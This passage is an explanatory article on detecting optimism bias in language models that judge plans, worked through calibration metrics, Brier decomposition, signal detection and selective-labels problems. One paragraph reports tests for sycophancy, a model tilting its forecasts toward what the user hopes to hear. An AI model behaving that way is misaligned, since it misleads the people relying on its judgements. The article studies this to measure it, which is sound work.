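# Optimism bias in language models that evaluate plans, and how to detect it against later outcomes

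## What counts as optimism in an evaluator of plans

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better results than actually occur. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people judging their own futures, and *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism* notes that they measure it in more than one way. Some studies ask whether people rate their own prospects above those of their peers. Others compare expectations with an objective standard, such as an actuarial risk or the grade a student later receives. Optimism as a personality trait differs from optimism bias because it is a general expectation that things will go well, which may be accurate.

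Researchers and companies now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge plans before anyone carries them out, so the question of optimism arises for these models. A plan is any proposal for action whose success someone can check later, such as a research design, business venture, policy or software change. The evaluator is the language model or person that judges the plan beforehand. Evaluators mostly judge plans that are not their own, so a comparison with peers' prospects rarely applies. The relevant standard is the realised outcome, meaning what happened when somebody carried out the plan, measured independently of the evaluator.

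### A research agent with more ideas than it can test

To use a language model as an evaluator, an operator writes a prompt containing the plan, any background they want to supply, and an instruction about the form of the answer. The model then generates text, often a justification followed by a number or a label, and a person or another program acts on it.

Automated research agents, which use language models to propose ideas and to write and run experiments, depend heavily on this step. Ideas are much easier to generate than to test, so the agent must choose which ones to pursue. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built an agent in which a language model reads the record of earlier findings and scores each new idea from 0 to 100 on utility, quality and exploration value (the case for trying an uncertain direction). The agent then runs the idea with the highest weighted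 sum of scores. Across three research tasks, it generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 led to progress. When the researchers instead tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, almost none succeeded, compared with 1–3% with the selection step.

The scores therefore carried some information about which ideas would work. These counts cannot show whether the scores were too high, because utility scores are not probabilities.

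### Four kinds of answer

Evaluators return a probability, a score, a verdict or a choice. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for probabilities, such as the chance, from 0 to 100, that a person in a short scenario passes an exam. Forecasting a measured quantity is similar. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five frontier models a working machine-learning solution, its score and a proposed change to the code, and asked them to predict the new score.

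A rubric score rates a plan on named qualities. The reviewer agent in *EvoSci* (2026) scores research ideas for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and scientific excitement, and adds an overall score. Only some of these scores refer to a future result. An experiment can show that an idea was less effective than expected, but it can't test in the same way whether the idea was exciting. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, also separates expert-perceived novelty from the recovery of an already published idea, because they compare the proposal with different things.

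A verdict accepts or rejects a plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models label 1,099 machine-learning proposals, with the experimental results removed, as high or low in methodological soundness. Other systems derive the verdict from scores. *TrustResearcher* (2025) describes an agent that averages the ratings of two reviewing models and prioritizes ideas above 3.5, roughly a "weak accept" in peer review.

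Lastly, an evaluator might only compare plans with each other, or rank them if there are more than two. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known benchmark results and asked models which idea in each pair had done better.

### Optimism as a signed error

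An evaluator is optimistic when its predictions, averaged over many plans, are higher than the results. The signed error for each plan is the prediction minus the outcome, so a positive average indicates optimism and a negative average indicates pessimism. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 ventures a 55% chance of success, and 8 succeed. Each success gives an error of −45 points and each failure an error of +55, for an average of +15. Subtracting the base rate of success among these comparable plans, 40%, from the mean forecast gives the same figure. A single error can't show optimism, because even a perfect judge of odds who answers 55% will miss by 45 or 55 points every time.

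Detecting optimism requires keeping the sign of each prediction error. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and reported the average absolute error, scaled by how much scores had been moving earlier in the same run. That measure shows which models' predictions are closest, but it gives the same value to a model that always predicts slightly too high as to one that always predicts too low by the same amount. The sign must also be defined so that "higher" means better for the plan. A low estimate of cost or finishing time is optimistic, so Bansal and colleagues reversed the sign for metrics on which a lower score is better.

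The average signed error also depends on which plans are included. The predictions that Bansal and colleagues collected understated both improvements and losses. The line fitted to the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, gives an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations for an idea that actually improved the score by 2, so the signed error is about −0.8. The line passes close to zero, so it gives a loss of about 1.2 for an idea that lowered the score by 2, and the signed error is about +0.8. This evaluator would therefore look pessimistic on a batch of good ideas and optimistic on a batch of harmful ones. Some understatement of this kind is normal in any forecaster with incomplete knowledge. Selection also matters, because someone who always picks the highest-rated plan should expect it to do worse than its rating if the ratings contain noise, even when they are unbiased on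 average. This result is known as the optimizer's curse.

### Faults that resemble optimism

Optimism is different from overconfidence. An optimistic evaluator overestimates plans' chances of success on average, while an overconfident one states more certainty than its accuracy warrants, whichever result it predicts. An evaluator that gives a 0% chance to a plan that succeeds is overconfident, but its error is −100 points, the most pessimistic possible. Overconfidence can also leave the average error at zero, as when an evaluator gives 90% to plans that succeed 70% of the time and 10% to an equal number that succeed 30% of the time. That evaluator is not optimistic overall, but it is poorly calibrated because its stated probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. Optimism can also occur without overconfidence. An evaluator that gives a 45% chance to plans of which 25% succeed is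 20 points too optimistic, yet it predicts failure with only 55% certainty and would be right 75% of the time. The output format in *EvoSci* separates the two by including a field for the reviewer's confidence beside the scores, so a reviewer can be highly confident that an idea is poor.

Leniency means rating plans higher than other raters do, whatever the outcomes. If a panel of experts puts the average chance of success at 40%, a model puts it at 55%, and 60% of the plans succeed, the model is both lenient and pessimistic. Much published evidence of "optimism" is evidence of leniency. Ho and colleagues, for example, use "optimism bias" for models that approve proposals which reviewers or experts had marked as unsound. Those marks are human judgements used as reference labels in place of measured outcomes. The labels may be good, but a disagreement between the model and the human raters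 doesn't show which is wrong.

Some evaluators acquiesce, meaning that they affirm whatever statement the prompt puts to them. Such an evaluator might answer 60% when asked how likely a plan is to succeed, and also 60% when asked how likely it is to fail. If half of such plans succeed, the evaluator seems optimistic when asked about success, because its answer is 10 points too high, but pessimistic when asked about failure, because that answer implies a 40% chance of success. The two implied chances average 50%, which shows no optimism. Cho and Koshiyama call this pattern "compound overclaim" and found it in GPT-5.4-mini. They describe it as joint inflation rather than directional optimism, but their headline measure amounts to adding the two answers and subtracting 100, so it would give this evaluator +20 and class it as optimistic.

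Sycophancy is favouring the answer the user seems to want. It produces optimism when a founder asks about her own company and pessimism when she asks about a rival's, so a sycophantic model's answer changes with the user even when the plan stays the same. Cho and Koshiyama reworded scenarios to concern "a person", "you" or "your friend", saw shifts of less than 2 points in two models, and concluded that sycophancy does not explain their results. Their test is narrow because the rewording changes whose prospects are at stake but does not state which answer the user hopes for. Bansal and colleagues tested three models for a related bias, favouring their own proposals, and found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero.

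Weak discrimination, the failure to rate plans that succeed higher than plans that fail, is a different fault from optimism. If 30% of plans in a field succeed, an evaluator that gives every plan a 30% chance is not optimistic, but it does not discriminate at all. An evaluator that adds 20 points to every plan's true chance of success is badly optimistic but ranks the plans perfectly. Recalibration, which adjusts ratings with a formula fitted to past outcomes, can subtract the 20 points but cannot make an evaluator better at telling which plans are stronger. Common accuracy figures measure only discrimination. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, actual results explained 49% of the variation in Claude Opus 5.5's predictions and 13% of the variation in those of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Adding a constant to every prediction would not change either percentage.

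### What each kind of answer needs

A probability needs a success criterion that is fixed in advance and includes a date. For example, if an evaluator had given each of the 1,100 ideas tested in DeepScientist a 20% chance of "working", its bias would depend on what "working" meant. If it meant improving on the existing method, only 21 ideas (about 2%) succeeded, and the evaluator was about 18 percentage points too optimistic. If it meant that the experiment ran to completion, the evaluator was probably too pessimistic, because human experts who examined 300 failed trials for Weng and colleagues found that implementation errors had stopped about 60% of them early, which leaves about 40% that ran. The criterion must also specify whether a coding mistake counts against the plan. This matters less when plans are precise. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58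 of the ideas gave nearly the same result whichever model wrote the code.

Measuring optimism in an evaluator's scores requires scoring the same ideas again, on the same scale, after they have been carried out. Without those later scores, an evaluator that gives every idea 8 out of 10 can't be called optimistic, because there is no outcome to compare with the 8. The evaluator fails to discriminate between ideas, and it is lenient if other raters give the same ideas a 5, but 8 might be the right score for all of them.

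*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares human ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Experts first scored the ideas for expected effectiveness from 1 to 10. Then 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and experts who did not know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects on the same scale. Scores for ideas written by a language model fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while scores for ideas written by people barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The first raters had been optimistic about the machine-written ideas by almost 1.9 points. The later scores are also judgements, and they came from a newly recruited panel, but a stricter panel would have lowered the scores for the human ideas too.

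Judging an evaluator's verdicts requires a rule for which plans deserved approval. Approving a plan that later fails is not automatically a mistake, since a 10% chance of success can justify a small experiment with a large potential benefit. Weng and colleagues built a reward for uncertainty into their selection formula, so their agent's decision to run an idea was not a prediction that it would succeed. Without a rule, an evaluator's verdicts depend on both its impression of the plan and its approval threshold, which is how favourable that impression must be for the plan to be approved.

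Changing the instructions can greatly shift a model's threshold for approving a plan. Under a standard prompt, the models that Ho and colleagues tested approved on average 74.0% of the proposals with low-soundness labels and 91.8% of those with high-soundness labels. When the researchers told the models to default to "low" unless a proposal was clearly strong, these figures fell to 19.9% and 36.2%. Weighted by the number of proposals in each group, overall approval fell from about 84% to about 29%. The reviewers' labels marked 58% of the proposals as sound, so by that standard the models went from far too generous to far too strict on the same proposals.

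A ranking cannot show optimism because it gives only the order of the plans, not how likely each is to succeed. One evaluator may give two plans a 90% and an 80% chance of success, and another may give them 10% and 5%, but both rank the first plan higher, and both are right if it turns out better. Mule and colleagues report that GPT-5 picked the better idea in 61.1% of pairs, and *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports 63.6% for a system tested on unpublished ideas. These figures measure discrimination, the ability to tell better ideas from worse ones, and are compatible with any degree of optimism or pessimism.

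In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent with a fixed experiment budget that only ranks its ideas by promise, so that it doesn't have to produce calibrated numerical predictions. *SciDER* (2026) calls absolute scores from language models noisy and poorly calibrated, so its agent asks for a ranking and converts it into numbers. With four ideas, the best receives 1 and the others 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These numbers show only the order of the ideas, since the top one gets a 1 even if all four are worthless. A ranking predicts an improvement only when it places a new plan above an option with a known result, such as the method already in use. An experiment can then show that the prediction was too favourable.

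## How to measure optimism once outcomes are known

When an evaluator outputs probabilities, its average signed error is the mean forecast minus the share of plans that succeeded. Medical statisticians use the same check on risk predictions and call it "calibration-in-the-large".

Suppose researchers carry out 100 plans, of which 50 are promising and 50 are weak. Half of the promising plans and a tenth of the weak ones succeed, so the base rate is 30%. Evaluator A distinguishes the two groups, giving promising plans a 75% chance of success and weak ones 35%. Evaluator B gives every plan 55%. Both evaluators' forecasts average 55%, which is 25 percentage points above the base rate, so both have a signed error of +0.25.

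When two evaluators judge the same plans, the difference between their signed errors equals the difference between their mean forecasts, because the success rate cancels out. This difference can be calculated before any outcomes are known, but it measures only how much more lenient one evaluator is than the other.

### The calibration curve

A calibration curve shows at which forecast levels the errors occur. To draw one, an analyst groups plans with similar forecasts, then plots each group's mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the share that succeeded on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the plans in that group succeeded less often than the evaluator predicted. Evaluator A has two points, at (75%, 50%) and (35%, 10%), and evaluator B has one, at (55%, 30%). All three lie 25 percentage points below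 the diagonal.

Real curves are rarely so regular. An evaluator may be too favourable to the plans it likes and too harsh on the rest, and these errors can cancel in the average. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend calibration curves with confidence intervals as the key tool because summary figures hide these opposing errors. They also warn that a curve's shape depends on how the analyst groups the predictions, and describe smoothed curves as an alternative.

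Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a calibration curve. If 30% of plans succeed, reaching 200 successes takes about 670 plans. For smaller datasets, they consider it defensible to estimate only an intercept and a slope.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

To get the intercept and slope, code each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and fit a line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. For evaluator A the line is

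success rate = −0.25 + 1 × forecast.

The slope describes the spread of the forecasts. A slope of 1 means that when the forecast rises by 10 points, the success rate also rises by 10 points. The forecasts are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too timid if it is above 1. Evaluator B has no slope because its forecasts never vary.

The intercept measures an evaluator's average error only when the slope is fixed at 1. Suppose evaluator C gives the promising half of the plans 58%, which is 8 points too high, and the weak half 2%, which is 8 points too low. Its average signed error is zero. If the slope is also estimated, the fitted line has a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of +0.09. This intercept looks like pessimism, but it is only the predicted success rate for a plan with a forecast of 0%. With the slope fixed at 1, evaluator C's intercept is zero.

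Statisticians usually fit this regression on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), because a straight line fitted to probabilities can go below 0 or above 1. The targets are still an intercept of 0, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, and a slope of 1, estimated freely. A negative intercept means that the forecasts were too high, but its size is no longer in percentage points. Evaluators A and B have the same signed error, but their log-odds intercepts are −1.24 and −1.05. Evaluator A's slope becomes 1.28, because subtracting 25 points lowers the log-odds more for a forecast of 35% than for one of 75%. Anyone who wants to know how many points too high the forecasts were should also report the plain signed error.

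Detecting optimism requires the intercept as well as the slope. On the probability scale, evaluator A's slope is perfect even though its forecasts are 25 points too high. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. In a medical example, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The slope was 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but the intercept was +0.81, and 23% more tumours were malignant than the model had predicted.

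The slope also depends on which variable is regressed on which. Suppose evaluator A corrects its forecasts to 50% and 10%, which makes them perfectly calibrated. Regressing outcomes on these forecasts gives a slope of 1, but regressing forecasts on outcomes gives only 0.19, because the mean forecast is 43% for plans that succeed and 24% for plans that fail. Nobody can know in advance which of the promising plans will succeed, so the forecasts must vary less than the results. Bansal and colleagues regressed predicted score changes on actual ones, so their slope of about 0.6 is compatible with good calibration.

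### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. A lower score is better. When evaluator A gives a promising plan a 75% chance of success, the squared error is 0.0625 if the plan succeeds and 0.5625 if it fails. Half of these plans succeed, so their average squared error is 0.3125. The average for the weak plans is 0.1525, so evaluator A's overall Brier score is 0.2325. Evaluator B's is 0.2725.

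Squaring removes the sign, so a Brier score cannot show on its own whether an evaluator was too favourable. It can be split into parts, however, and one part is the square of the signed error. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, starts from this split:

Brier score = variance of the errors + (signed error)².

The squared signed error is 0.25² = 0.0625 for both evaluators. Subtracting 25 points from every forecast removes this part and leaves 0.17 for evaluator A and 0.21 for evaluator B. The difference between them is not due to optimism.

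An older split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, shows where the remaining difference comes from. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it step by step. Take a group of plans that all received the forecast p and of which a share q succeeded. Their average squared error is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the group's squared calibration error, and the second is the part that would remain if the forecast were exactly q. Averaging over the groups and comparing each q with the base rate gives

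Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between the groups' success rates and the base rate, so it is large when an evaluator sorts plans into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate), which no evaluator can change. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0625 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.2325 for evaluator A and 0.0625 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.2725 for evaluator B. Evaluator B's resolution is 0 because it puts all the plans into one group.

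Here, reliability equals the squared signed error only because every group is wrong by the same amount. Evaluator C has a reliability of 0.0064 but a signed error of zero, so a poor reliability figure is not evidence of optimism.

The uncertainty term, 0.21, is also the score a forecaster would get by giving every plan the base rate of 30%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if it scores below that benchmark. Evaluator A fails this test with a score of 0.2325, because its optimism raises its score by more than its ability to tell promising plans from weak ones lowers it. It passes easily once the 25 points are subtracted from its forecasts.

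The same arithmetic works on published results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that a coding agent would complete each of 100 software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work began averaged 99%, but only 22% of the tasks succeeded, giving a signed error of 0.77. Its Brier score was also 0.77, of which 0.77² ≈ 0.59 is squared signed error. The two scores match because, when a forecast is near 100%, both the error and its square are close to 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so both averages are close to the failure rate of 78%. Kaddour and colleagues call the signed error "overconfidence", but they calculate it as the mean estimate minus the success rate, so it is optimism in the sense used here.

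For a measured quantity, such as the effect of a policy, the mean squared error replaces the Brier score and the same split applies. The outcome is often an estimate with sampling noise, which inflates squared errors but tends to average out of a signed error. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, corrects for this noise by subtracting the squared standard error of each result. The correction lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145 on the 538 questions where it was possible.

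### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful plan has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the forecasts separate successes from failures no better than chance, and 1 means every successful plan ranks above every failed one.

In the example, 30 successes and 70 failures make 2,100 pairs. Evaluator A rates the successful plan higher in 1,125 pairs, lower in 125 and the same in 850, so its AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or 0.74. Evaluator B rates both plans the same in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

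AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors would then advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

### Why expected calibration error cannot show optimism

Many studies of language models report expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of plans in it. Because the differences are absolute, ECE does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

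The table adds an evaluator D, which gives every plan a 5% chance.

| Evaluator | Forecast for promising / weak plans | Signed error | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% / 35% | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2325 | 0.74 |
| B | 55% / 55% | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| C | 58% / 2% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1764 | 0.74 |
| D | 5% / 5% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |

Evaluators B and D match on every measure except signed error, yet one is badly optimistic and the other badly pessimistic. The same problem appears in real data. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates while an agent was still working. Halfway through, its signed error was +0.10 and its ECE was 0.19. At three quarters, its signed error was −0.10 and its ECE was 0.21. The ECE alone would not show that the error had changed direction.

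ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual binned estimate as biased upwards. Suppose 100 plans each have a 30% chance of success, and an evaluator's forecasts are all within a fraction of a point of 30%. The evaluator has almost no error, but if an analyst sorts the plans into ten bins of ten, the success rates in the bins will vary by chance, and the expected ECE is about 0.11.

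*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a signed version of calibration error, which averages the success rate minus the forecast across bins weighted by size. However the sample is binned, the result equals the overall success rate minus the mean forecast, which is the signed error (mean forecast minus success rate) with its sign reversed. Errors in different bins can cancel in the signed version, so it is sensible to report the unsigned version too, as *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) does.

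Measuring optimism requires the forecast probability that a plan will succeed. Many calibration studies instead use a model's confidence in its own answer, whether that answer is success or failure. By that measure, evaluator A is 75% confident that promising plans will succeed and right 50% of the time, and 65% confident that weak plans will fail and right 90% of the time. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so the difference between them is zero, even though A overestimates the chance of success by 25 points. Evaluator D, the pessimist, is 95% confident that plans will fail and right 70% of the time, so it appears overconfident by 25 points.

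### Verdicts

Measuring optimism in yes-or-no verdicts starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of successful plans that the evaluator approved, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed plans that it approved. If evaluator A approves every plan with a forecast of at least 50%, it approves the 50 promising plans, which include 25 of the 30 successes and 25 of the 70 failures. Its hit rate is then 83% and its false-positive rate is 36%. The false-positive rate differs from the share of approved plans that fail, which is 50% here.

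Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, converts these rates into two separate quantities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide when to act, gives the standard formulas:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if the evaluator approves successes and failures equally often, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion, c, locates the approval threshold and is negative if the evaluator approves plans readily, positive if it is conservative. For evaluator A, z(83%) is 0.97 and z(36%) is −0.37, so d′ is 1.33 and c is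 −0.30. These formulas assume that the evaluator's impressions of successful and failed plans follow normal distributions with the same spread.

With the same 50% threshold, evaluator B approves everything, so its hit rate and false-positive rate are both 100%, where z is infinite. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* describes the usual correction, which is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false positives, and 1 to the numbers of successes and failures. Evaluator B then has a c of −2.30 and a d′ of −0.31. Its true sensitivity is zero, and d′ is slightly negative only because the correction lowers the hit rate, based on 30 successes, more than the false-positive rate, based on 70 failures.

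Applying these formulas to the experiment by Ho and colleagues shows that stricter instructions mainly moved the models' threshold and did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. If the reviewers' soundness labels are treated as outcomes, the models' average approval rates imply a d′ of 0.75 and a c of −1.02 under the standard prompt, and a d′ of 0.49 and a c of +0.60 under the strict prompt. Other changes can affect both measures. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three language models through 168,000 trials at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the generated text is. Higher temperatures shifted the threshold and also raised sensitivity.

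A low threshold can be a sensible response to the stakes, so a negative criterion does not prove optimism. Doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, because missing a cancer is so harmful. With this threshold, the model flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, which gives a c of about −0.66. Its probabilities were too low on average, so the verdicts were liberal because of the low threshold.

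Optimism can also leave the verdicts unchanged. Correcting evaluator A's forecasts to 50% and 10% doesn't change which plans it approves at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 30%, the same correction would reduce its approvals from all 100 plans to the promising 50. Anyone measuring optimism should therefore ask for probabilities, even if the decision is only yes or no.

### Rubric scores before and after

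Rubric scores are easiest to check when the right score is known. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 short answers written to satisfy or miss particular items on a ten-item checklist. It subtracts each answer's true total from the judge's total and calls the average signed error, in checklist items, leniency. A research proposal has no known score, so somebody has to score the finished work.

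Evaluators first score the plans on a quality that raters can later judge from the results, such as effectiveness. The organisers then choose which plans to carry out, ideally at random to avoid the optimizer's curse. Independent raters who have not seen the first scores judge the results on the same scale, and the organisers subtract these later scores from the earlier ones.

A drop in the scores might mean only that the later raters are stricter, so the study needs a comparison group of plans that goes through the same steps. Suppose the plans of interest fall from 8 to 5 and the comparison plans from 6 to 5. If the comparison plans fell only because the later raters were a point stricter, the original evaluators overrated the plans of interest by 3 − 1 = 2 points. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, the same subtraction gives 1.87 − 0.05 = 1.82 points.

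The drawback of a comparison group is that any optimism both groups share also cancels. If the two panels were equally strict, the original evaluators overrated the comparison plans by 1 point and the plans of interest by 3. The subtraction gives 2 whether or not the panels were equally strict, so it measures only how much more the evaluators overrated one group than the other. Having the later panel score some of the original proposals too would show how its strictness compares with the original panel's.

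### How many plans, and from how many sources

Luck affects how many plans succeed. With 100 independent plans and a 30% base rate, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Evaluator B's forecasts are constant, so this is also the standard error of its signed error, and a 95% interval runs from about +16 to +34 points. In general, the standard error is √(variance of the errors/number of plans). That variance is the first part of Hebling Vieira's split. For evaluator A it is 0.17, which gives a slightly smaller standard error of 4.1 points.

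So a hundred plans are enough to detect optimism of 25 points but not of 5. At this base rate, narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side takes about 320 plans, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,000.

The other statistics need more data. The formulas in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* give evaluator A's log-odds slope of 1.28 a standard error of about 0.32, so 100 plans are too few to distinguish it from a slope of 1. Kaddour and colleagues had the same problem with 100 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before the work began had a signed error of +0.35, far too large to be explained by chance, but their AUROC of 0.62 had an interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so it is unclear whether the estimates were informative at all.

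These calculations assume that the plans succeed or fail independently. Plans from one source often do not, because a shared team, dataset or market can help or hurt all of them. Suppose the 100 plans come from ten teams with ten plans each, and each team's plans all succeed or fail together. There would then be only ten independent results, the standard error would rise to 14.5 points, and a signed error of +25 points could be due to chance.

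The dependence is usually weaker. With groups of m plans and a correlation r between the outcomes within a group, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. A correlation of 0.2 in groups of ten gives a factor of 2.8, so the 100 plans give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the standard error is 7.7 points. Asking the evaluator about each plan several times does not help, because it adds no outcomes.

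The remedy is to treat the source as the unit of analysis, which statisticians call clustering. An analyst can resample whole sources with replacement, recalculate the signed error each time, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. Vivalt's 1,459 forecasting questions about economics experiments come from only 36 papers, so she resamples papers rather than questions and gives each paper equal weight. The weighting also matters, since GPT-5.5's mean squared error is 0.032 when papers count equally and 0.026 when questions do. Neither resampling nor weighting helps if outcomes are missing because nobody carried out the plans, or if the evaluator had already seen the results.

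## When the record of outcomes misleads

The calculations so far assume that every plan has an outcome, that the evaluator did not know the outcome beforehand, and that the outcome depends on the plan's quality. Records of real plans often break these assumptions, which can make an unbiased evaluator look optimistic or an optimistic one look accurate.

### Rejected plans leave no outcomes

Organisations rarely carry out plans they reject, so their records show which approved plans failed but seldom which rejected plans would have succeeded. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

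D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a model rejected a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment data showed which of them was right, but when the model approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no data because the loan was never made. This makes optimism hard to detect, because an over-generous evaluator makes most of its extra mistakes on plans that people turned down.

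If an organisation carries out only the promising plans, the record of outcomes can make an evaluator look more or less optimistic than it is. Evaluator C in the previous section gave the promising half of 100 plans a 58% chance of success, which is 8 points too high, and the weak half 2%, which is 8 points too low. Its signed error is zero over all 100 plans but +8 points over the ones carried out. An evaluator that gives the promising plans 50% and the weak ones 30% has no error on the plans carried out, but it is 10 points too optimistic overall.

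The choice of plans may also depend on something the evaluator never saw. Suppose many ventures look identical on paper, but half have strong teams and succeed 50% of the time, and half have weak teams and succeed 10% of the time. Overall, 30% succeed, so an evaluator that reads only the written plans and gives each a 45% chance is 15 points too optimistic. If investors meet the teams and fund only the strong ones, the funded ventures succeed 50% of the time, and the evaluator looks 5 points too pessimistic.

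Analysts often correct for selection by giving extra weight to executed plans that resemble the unexecuted ones. That doesn't help here, because all the plans look the same. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simulation with this problem, in which the decision to test a patient depended partly on a factor missing from the model's inputs. Weighting by the recorded inputs made no difference, but including the missing factor in the weights restored the model's ability to rank patients, with an AUROC of 0.638.

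Weighting requires two conditions. Among plans with similar recorded features, execution must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of plan must have some chance of being executed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states these conditions for the general case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the record includes every relevant factor. For instance, if reviewers always reject a certain kind of plan, there are no executed plans of that kind to weight.

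The remedy is to carry out a random share of the rejected plans, which meets both conditions by design. Suppose an organisation executes the 50 promising plans and a random 10 of the 50 weak ones. Each of those 10 had a one in five chance of being selected, so it counts as five plans. If 25 promising plans and 1 of the 10 weak ones succeed, the estimated base rate is (25 + 5)/100, or 30%, and evaluator C's signed error is correctly zero. The standard error is about 5.9 points, compared with 4.1 if the organisation had carried out all 100 plans. DeepScientist reports a similar test of randomly chosen ideas. Almost none worked, which suggests that the agent's selection step was not rejecting many good ones.

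If nobody can carry out the rejected plans, an analyst can still calculate limits on an evaluator's error. When 50 of 100 plans go ahead and 25 succeed, the base rate for all 100 must lie between 25%, if every rejected plan would have failed, and 75%, if every one would have succeeded. Evaluator B's mean forecast is 55%, so its signed error is between −20 and +30 points. The width of this range equals the share of plans that nobody carried out. Lenient decision makers can help narrow the range because they approve some plans that stricter colleagues would refuse. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences in a method they call "contraction".

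Recalibration can also go wrong when outcomes are recorded only for the cases a model accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an extreme example in which every applicant would have a good outcome, but a model accepts only a tenth of them. Retraining the model on that tenth pushes its ratings of the rest as low as they can go. The model keeps rejecting those applicants, so there are never any outcomes for them that could correct its ratings.

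### The highest-rated plan disappoints

Choosing plans by their ratings also introduces the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If the ratings are noisy, the chosen plans tend to do worse than their ratings predicted, even when the ratings are unbiased.

To derive its size, suppose that the true values of n plans follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The evaluator's rating of each plan is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance τ². The ratings are unbiased because the errors average zero over all plans, and the variance of the ratings is σ² + τ².

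A plan with a high rating is probably better than average, but it probably also benefited from a favourable error. The expected true value of a plan with rating r is

μ + [σ²/(σ² + τ²)] × (r − μ).

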